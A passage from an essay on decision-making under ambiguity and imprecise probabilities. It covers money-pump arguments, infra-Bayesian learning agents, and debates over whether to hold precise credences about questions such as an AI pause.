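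The proof needs several more assumptions. The agent's preferences must be transitive and complete both before and after learning, and what they want mustn't change. Every preference must survive some sufficiently small penalty, which excludes people who avoid ambiguity only to break ties. The agent must predict their own later choices, though a different series of offers exploits people who don't. Completeness excludes anyone who follows maximality, which leaves some options unranked; Gustafsson has a separate argument against such agents. Some philosophers defend "resolute" agents, who stick to a plan even when they would now prefer to drop it, and Elga and Gustafsson cite replies to that defence.

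Ellsberg denied that people with these preferences throw away utility. The proof shows that they do, given its assumptions, but that doesn't yet make them irrational. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge in a footnote that establishing irrationality would also require showing that suitable preferences without ambiguity aversion avoid such pumps, and answering the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

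### The ghost of a bet

An agent using fool's method has complete preferences and strictly prefers both of the common choices, so if the agent can't be exploited, the method must violate some other assumption. It violates Learning Elimination by using what fool calls a virtual interval.

Suppose a ticket pays $9 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is green, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is blue. It is worth exactly $3, because the uncertainty about green and the uncertainty about blue cancel. If the coin lands heads, the ticket becomes a bet on green, worth $4 by the first number and $2 by the second. The agent remembers that the ticket had no spread when they got it, so they cancel the new spread with a virtual interval of −$1 and +$1, which Fool calls "the ghost of a departed bet", and still value the ticket at $3. Someone who had a plain ticket on green all along, and saw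 an irrelevant coin land heads, would value it at $2.

This memory prevents both pumps. If Percy adopts the method, he looks at the fair coin for free and keeps whichever bet he gets, because cancelling would leave him with only the virtual interval, whose minimum is −11 cents. In the urn, an agent who has the green-or-blue ticket and learns that the ball isn't blue still values the ticket at $4.37. Swapping it for red would add red's spread to the virtual interval instead of cancelling it, and the minimum would fall to $3.09, so the agent keeps betting on green. But someone who started with a ticket on red and heard the same news would keep betting on red. The two have the same information about red and green, and differ only in what they would have won if the ball had been blue, which they know it isn't.

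Several commenters thought this was a fault. One said that a choice should depend only on what you know about the possible outcomes, and a past coin toss tells you nothing about the urn. Fool answered that the probabilities don't settle these choices, so a remembered quantity may do so, much as a Bayesian may break a tie in any way. Fool also borrowed an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than pick a child herself, but once the coin has landed she doesn't want to toss it again.

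The mother cares about fairness, so the toss is part of what she values. A bettor who wants only the $9 has no such reason to let the past matter, and the analogy shows only that preferences which depend on the past can be consistent. Learning Elimination is very plausible for that bettor. Still, the proof shows only that ambiguity-averse people with complete preferences must either be exploitable or let outcomes they have ruled out affect what they do. The second option is a real drawback, but it doesn't lose them money. It does require a good memory, because an agent who forgot the virtual interval could be exploited again.

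### Choosing a policy in advance

In 2014 another commenter blamed Percy's loss on updating rather than the maxmin rule. Suppose that before he sees anything, Percy chooses a plan for what to do after each observation, and then sticks to it. With the fair coin, accepting whichever bet comes up is worth 5 cents at every weighting. Accepting only one of the bets is worth −3 cents at worst, and refusing both is worth nothing. So he plans to accept either bet, and has no reason to avoid looking.

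The commenter who had devised the fair-coin variant objected that Percy would then act just like a Bayesian, with no ambiguity aversion left. The reply described a case where some ambiguity aversion remains. Suppose Percy can work out beforehand that only the heads bet is offered anywhere in the world. Nothing hedges that bet, so his best policy is to refuse it. The same is true if only the tails bet is offered. He accepts only if the world actually splits into two copies, with a different bet in each. No single credence in heads makes it best to refuse the heads bet in the first case and the tails bet in the second, so he still isn't a standard Bayesian.

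Percy's choice therefore depends on what he thought might happen when he fixed his policy, and that policy is the virtual interval expressed as a plan. Two people with the same evidence who face the same heads bet can rightly choose differently if only one of them might have faced the tails bet.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism turns this idea into a theory of learning agents. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor. According to the podcast AXRP (2021), they wanted to handle environments that may not exactly match any hypothesis the agent can consider. An agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so none of its hypotheses can describe that world completely. A hypothesis in this theory is roughly a credal set, which might, for example, require every other digit in a sequence to be 0 and leave the rest open. The agent picks the policy with the best worst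 case.

Diffractor and Vanessa explain the update rule with a small game in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). You see a fair coin land and then say "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, you get a reward of 1 if your word matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In the REVERSE HEADS environment, you get 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever you say. If it lands heads, you get 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". You don't know which environment you are in and have no probability for either.

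Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the only question is what to say after heads. Always saying "tails" yields an average of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, while matching the coin yields 1 and 0.25. Always saying "tails" is the better policy because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for matching the coin.

Now the coin lands heads. If you forget the other branch, each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and they look equally good. The infra-Bayesian agent instead remembers what the tails branch contributed to the average, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Counting that, "tails" is worth at least 0.5 and "heads" only 0.25, in agreement with the original policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*,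 write this update (before rescaling) as

(μ, b) → (μL, b + μ((1 − L)g))

where μ is one of the agent's distributions, L is 1 in the cases that fit the observation and 0 elsewhere, g is the payoff, and b is an offset that stores value from branches that didn't happen. An agent with only one distribution adds the same offset to every option, so the offset never changes the ranking and the rule reduces to Bayes's. With several distributions, the offset can change which of them is worst. The rule therefore breaks Learning Elimination, as fool's method does, and for the same purpose.

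Supporters also argue that Bayesians are exploitable. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Brittany Gelb describes Omega, a powerful predictor who chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask Bob. Bob can decline to play, but if he plays, he wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. He gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round. But Omega predicts his answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. This happens three times in four, so Bob loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. An agent who considers every way Omega might choose the question declines. Bob could decline too if he believed that the right answer depended on the one he gave, much as Paranoid Perry would. He loses because his hypotheses leave out Omega's real strategy, so the example counts against Bayesians who can't consider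 every hypothesis, not against the ideal reasoner Yudkowsky had in mind.

Recent papers study whether infra-Bayesian agents can learn, and how fast. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, each with a fixed credal set of outcomes that the agent doesn't know. The agent's regret is how far its total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known those sets. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves tighter limits on regret but doesn't address computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient method for one linear case. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Small generalizations, such as replacing a ball-shaped set of outcomes with a simplex (a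 triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), make the problem NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. These results show that the theory is workable, but not that its goal is the right one, because they measure success against a guaranteed minimum, which is easier to match than the best the agent could have achieved.

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often. In risky worlds, that lever sometimes carries a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6, the same as that of a Bayesian agent that knew the 99% figure. A Bayesian agent that assumed 1% had a median regret of about 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct figure. Worst-case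 reasoning protected the agent against a badly wrong prior but increased its regret when risky worlds were rare.

That drawback is the usual objection to the theory. A critic on LessWrong imagined an agent playing a gambling game in a world where a meteor might crash through the ceiling at any moment, and suggested that an agent who assumes the worst would think only about the meteor. A defender replied that if the meteor kills you whatever you do, every action scores the same under that hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices in the game. The critic pointed out that some actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes, are still worth more if the meteor is coming. The defender conceded that an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend its time on goodbyes. An agent that gives the meteor an ordinary probability of, say, 5% would not, because the small benefit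 of a goodbye then counts for very little. So the agent avoids the problem by giving the meteor a precise probability, but the theory doesn't say which other uncertainties should get one.

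## The AI pause example and the case for withholding a best guess

The coin and urn examples had fixed prizes and a short list of outcomes. Forecasts about advanced AI have neither, and people who disagree about single numbers can end up arguing about the numbers instead of AI. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky on the subject, describes how this happens in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023).

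Ngo contrasts two norms for discussing unprecedented events. Under "inside view norms", you report the credence your own model gives. Under "Knightian norms", you first adjust it for flaws and gaps in the model that you can't identify. Someone who can't imagine a future in which humans cooperate with aliens might report a credence near 0 under the first norm and 10% to 30% under the second. If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, a listener who assumes the figure is already adjusted will answer that nobody can predict the future that well, and the two never discuss the reasons behind it. Ngo advises describing the model instead ("I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive") and letting listeners adjust for themselves.

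The first comment recommended Soares's posts for a summary of the reasons not to treat Knightian uncertainty as special. Another commenter replied that Ngo doesn't treat it as special, because he puts a number on it, and suggested calling it "model error". That seems right. Suppose your model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and you think there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong. By ordinary Bayesian arithmetic, your overall credence is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × f, where f is your prior, meaning what you would believe without the model. If f is 0.1, the total is 0.66, and if f is 0.8, it is 0.87. As a third commenter noted, doubting your model is reassuring only if your prior is reassuring. Ngo had mixed feelings about the word "Knightian", since it suggests uncertainty that nobody can reduce, but said his post was mainly about communication.

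### Whether to work on pausing AI

Anthony DiGiovanni, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes a more radical proposal in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), which draws on earlier writing with Jesse Clifton. He thinks that some beliefs shouldn't have a single number even after every adjustment.

His main example, written by Nicolas Macé, is about whether working to pause AI would lower or raise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A pause might let safety research catch up and give institutions time to prepare. But it might come while AI models are still too unlike the dangerous ones for researchers to learn much. Computing power and better algorithms could also accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards, or careful developers might obey the pause while reckless ones caught up. In the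 example, you think about this at length and find neither case stronger, but they don't seem equally strong either. If forced to guess, you would say "lower", but the guess would feel arbitrary.

DiGiovanni says you may suspend judgment and answer "none of the above" when asked whether a pause is more likely, less likely or exactly as likely to lower the risk as to raise it. He models this state with a set of probability distributions, called a credal set or, in his term, a representor, and updates each distribution by Bayes's rule. Suppose the distributions in your set give probabilities p from 0.4 to 0.7 that a pause would lower the risk. If the possible benefit and harm are one unit each, working for a pause has an expected value of 2p − 1, which ranges from −0.2 to +0.4. Doing nothing has a value of 0. Neither option does better under every distribution, so DiGiovanni's decision rule,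 maximality, permits both.

DiGiovanni separates this state from several others that a precise Bayesian can accept: wide error bars, an adjustment for model error, an expectation that your credence will change with more thought, and distrust of your own attempts to calculate the ideal number. Soares's advice about black swans and Ngo's adjustment both belong on that list. DiGiovanni also distinguishes his view from infra-Bayesianism, which gives up precise credences because the world is more complex than the agent. He gives them up because the evidence may not favour any one number over its neighbours.

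### Six thousand more signatures

A small piece of evidence can show whether someone has suspended judgment or has a credence of 0.5. An open letter calling for an AI pause had nearly 34,000 signatures. Suppose you give some weight to the signatories' opinion, and the total then grows to 40,000. If nothing else changes, you have slightly more reason to think a pause would help.

If this evidence multiplies the odds by 1.05, a precise credence of 0.5 rises to about 0.51, and someone who was exactly balanced should now favour working for a pause. The range from 0.4 to 0.7 moves to about 0.41 to 0.71, which still includes 0.5, so the question stays open. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The evidence would have to multiply the original odds by at least 1.5 to settle the question in favour of a pause, or divide them by at least 2.3 to settle it against. If the answer depends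 on several things and you can study only some of them, your research may also narrow the range without ever moving it to one side of 0.5.

One critic, in an essay written for a 2026 competition, doesn't share the intuition. If the letter grows faster than expected, the critic learns something and updates. The critic attributes the feeling of wavering to further thought, each bit of which moves their credence by more than the signatures do. This plausibly describes how many people feel about hard questions, and it is compatible with having a precise credence. DiGiovanni replied that the signatures were meant to show what suspended judgment implies, not to prove that anyone should suspend judgment. His case for suspending judgment depends on the claim that a single number would be arbitrary.

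### Arbitrary points and arbitrary edges

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that DiGiovanni keeps promising an argument against precise credences but never gives one. The only argument the reader could find was that a number can feel arbitrary, which the reader considered no reason to avoid it unless another method is less arbitrary. DiGiovanni answered that having no reason to pick one number over many others is itself a strong objection. The reader replied that every belief is arbitrary at some level, because it ultimately depends on how some neurons fired.

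The complaint is partly fair. The objection shows that a precise number has a drawback, but a precise Bayesian can accept it in order to have a complete ranking of options. A precise Bayesian can also reply that if 0.55 is arbitrary, so are the endpoints 0.4 and 0.7. DiGiovanni agrees. He thinks beliefs are vague, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap, and that a credal set is an imperfect model but still requires fewer arbitrary choices than a single number. Someone who can't decide whether the range starts at 0.40 or 0.42 suspends judgment either way, but someone who uses a single number has to settle whether it is 0.49 or 0.51 before acting. This advantage disappears when the edge of the range is close to 0.5.

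DiGiovanni argues against averaging over the set the way the precise Bayesian does with the A_p distribution. He says the weights would be as hard to justify as the original number, and that equal weights give different answers depending on how you describe the problem. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1. The chance that a cube's side is under a half is 1/2 if every length is equally likely, but 1/4 if every face area is equally likely.

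The same thing can happen with the pause. Suppose it lowers the risk only if two independent conditions both hold, and you put the probability of each anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that both hold then runs from 0.25 to 0.81, with a midpoint of 0.53. If you take the midpoint for each condition first, you get 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The first result favours working for a pause, and the second counts against it. With Yudkowsky's coin, you at least had a reason to treat heads and tails alike, because swapping them left your knowledge unchanged, but the arguments about a pause have no such symmetry.

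Some precise Bayesians think this demand for justification misunderstands what a prior is for. In July 2024, DiGiovanni asked LessWrong readers what stopped them from accepting imprecise probabilities. One answered that priors exist to represent uncertainty when evidence is weak or absent, so it doesn't matter whether the evidence "warrants" the number. DiGiovanni replied that no single prior seems to represent what he knows. The reader called this a very strong claim and compared it to a mistake about the biased coin. A distribution over the coin's possible biases fits someone's ignorance well, but they might think no distribution does because they don't expect 30% heads or any other particular share.

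DiGiovanni then asked for the reader's prior that a superintelligence in 1,000 years will have values close to those of people alive today, and for a reason to think this number alone represents what the reader knows. The reader gave no number and said the two of them disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The reader's point about the coin is correct, but it covers a case where the possible biases are easy to list. Neither side showed whether the question about superintelligence has a single best prior.

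### Acting without a best guess

Soares had argued that whatever you call your uncertainty, you "cash out" your credences when you act. DiGiovanni replies that which option has better total consequences is a separate question from which option you should choose. You can leave the first open and answer the second on other grounds. For example, many moral views give you a duty to oppose ongoing atrocities, and DiGiovanni thinks this duty favours working to end factory farming. You might instead study how to make decisions like this one. If someone forces you to name a number, you can name your best one without adopting it as your belief.

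This answers Soares, because a choice made for other reasons doesn't reveal a hidden credence about consequences. But it works only for people who have other reasons, and someone who cares only about total consequences has none left once maximality permits both options. DiGiovanni says it is partly an open question what these other reasons would be.

This limitation is serious because maximality can permit a great deal. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who in 2020 compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Bed nets might increase population growth, which affects natural resources, wild animals, technology and perhaps the risk of extinction. Some plausible ways of weighing these effects favour Make-A-Wish, so maximality permits giving to either charity.

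Some philosophers think this result discredits imprecise beliefs. DiGiovanni instead blames the goal of improving the whole future for everyone. Maximality still forbids wandering into traffic if you want to avoid injury, because the road isn't safer than the pavement under any plausible distribution. He has a point that people shouldn't change their beliefs merely to get a more convenient answer. But maximality gives very little advice to an impartial altruist, who gives equal weight to everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live.

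### What forecasting records support

Precise forecasts have a good record on some hard questions. Superforecasters, the most accurate participants in large forecasting tournaments, predict geopolitical events much better than chance. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 10% makes their scores significantly worse, though rounding to the nearest 5% does not. An earlier essay on the EA Forum used these results to argue against vague estimates. If your best guess is 12%, reporting 10% loses information and carries the error into every later calculation.

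The essay recommends giving the exact number together with its resilience, which is how much you expect it to change. You might put the chance of a famine at 12% and add that five more hours of research would probably move it by 6 percentage points. Like the A_p distribution, this records how firm a credence is while keeping the single number. It is good advice for anyone who has a best guess, but someone who has suspended judgment has no precise credence to report. DiGiovanni's question is also about what people should believe, not how they should communicate it.

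DiGiovanni accepts that forecasters' exact figures can contain information, but he denies that we can infer from this how precise to be about the distant future, where nobody has a track record. He quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied expert predictions and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. DiGiovanni adds that decisions about the far future combine many uncertain quantities, so moderate imprecision in each can leave the total completely unclear.

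The 2026 critic answered that the same reasoning would stop anyone from forecasting 2027, since no forecaster has a record for that year either. Predictability declines gradually from dice to elections to the far future, and the critic sees no principled place to draw a line. DiGiovanni draws it where imprecision starts to affect the decision. He thinks almost all real beliefs are imprecise, but that everyday decisions usually come out the same under every distribution, while decisions about the far future do not. For example, you would eat a sandwich whether the chance that it will kill you is one in a million or one in a billion. This is a good reply for everyday decisions, but it doesn't show how wide the range should be for an AI pause. A range of only 0.52 to 0.6 would favour working for one.

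The critic thinks impartial altruists should act as if their probabilities were precise, even if they rarely write them down. Unknown possibilities are a problem for all decisions, since nobody can list every way even a sandwich might be dangerous, yet people still decide. Mathematicians can often tell that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, so a judgment may be well founded even when nobody can explain why. These are reasons to take intuitions seriously, but they are weaker reasons to trust an intuition about the far future, because mathematicians eventually find out whether they were right.

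### The 2026 competition

That essay was written for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, held from 17 to 23 August 2026. "Cluelessness" here means having no idea whether an action makes the world better or worse overall. The organizers invited critiques of a later series by DiGiovanni, which argues that impartial altruists are clueless in this sense because many consequences of their actions have never occurred to them. *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (Will Aldred, 2026) reports 76 entries. The winner received $2,500 and two runners-up $1,500 each. The judges didn't award a further prize of up to $50,000, and their minds had "not been significantly changed".

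The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, who had all worked on the arguments being criticized, so their verdict is weak evidence about who is right. But two of the winning essays found weaknesses in maximality.

One showed that the rule can permit an option that isn't best under any distribution. Suppose option A is worth 10 if a pause would lower the risk and 0 if it would raise it, option B is worth the reverse, and option C is worth 4.5 either way. If the probability that a pause would lower the risk is between 0.4 and 0.7, A is worth between 4 and 7 and B between 3 and 6, so neither beats C under every distribution. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B is worth 5 under all of them, so you should never choose C if you can toss a coin. The essay recommends ruling out options like C and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution. One judge liked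 the argument but thought meeting that condition was very weak support for an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution and terrible under another.

Magnus Vinding, whose *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* was a joint runner-up, objected that a single dissenting distribution can turn a clear preference into no preference. He proposed measuring how strongly a credal set supports an option. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. Working for a pause, with a range of −0.2 to +0.4, has a midpoint of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.3, so it beats doing nothing to degree 1/3. A judge replied that the edges of anyone's set are too fuzzy for even this measure to be reliable. But maximality depends on the same edges, so this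 is a strange way to defend it.

### Can someone with incomplete preferences be exploited?

In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), DiGiovanni argues that we can't determine which beliefs are rational from how well they perform. This matters because defenders of precise credences could argue that anyone who departs from them will lose money. To avoid a Dutch book, your betting prices must fit some probability distribution, but any distribution will do. Someone 90% confident that a pause would help and someone 10% confident can both avoid sure losses. You could instead compare how well beliefs do on average across a range of problems, but then you have to decide how common each problem is. In the lever experiment by Aryal and colleagues, for example, the infra-Bayesian agent's relative performance depended on how many worlds were risky. For the same reasons, performance can't establish that credal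 sets are better than precise credences.

Elga and Gustafsson's proof doesn't apply to people who follow maximality, partly because it assumes complete preferences. It also assumes an agent who prefers a bet on H to a bet on U, and a bet against H to a bet against U. Under maximality, the first preference requires H to be more probable than U on every distribution, and the second requires H to be less probable than U on every distribution, so nobody can have both. In Ellsberg's urn, maximality permits the common choices but doesn't recommend them.

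Gustafsson argues separately for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The urn illustrates the basic idea. A ticket that pays $9 on red is worth $3, and one that pays $9 on green is worth $2 under one distribution and $4 under the other. Maximality doesn't rank the two tickets, even if the red one carries a 1-cent fee. Suppose you swap a red ticket with no fee for the green ticket, then swap that for a red ticket with the fee. Maximality permits both swaps, and you end up a cent worse off than if you had refused them.

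You don't have to make both swaps, so Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution, which says roughly that you should avoid situations where you might make yourself worse off and can't make yourself better off. A LessWrong commenter found this unconvincing, because you can enter the situation and not make the bad choice. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the EA Forum, also argues that the money pump for completeness depends on an assumption that is probably false.

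You can avoid the loss by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Once you have given up the red ticket without the fee, you refuse the red ticket with the fee. Critics answer that this policy gradually fills the gaps in your preferences. They add that when chance determines the later offers, you may have to fill the gaps in advance or risk following a plan worse than another you could have chosen. A defender replies that the gaps close only after you have turned down a wide range of options, which may never happen.

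Like fool's virtual interval, this policy prevents losses by making choices depend on the past. Two people with identical green tickets may respond differently to the same offer because one of them used to own a better red ticket. DiGiovanni is also sympathetic to time-slice rationality, the view that whether a choice is rational depends only on the agent's state at that moment. On that view, losing a cent over two separate choices needn't make either one irrational. But someone who accepts this view has little reason to follow the policy, since it would have them refuse a ticket because of one they gave up earlier.
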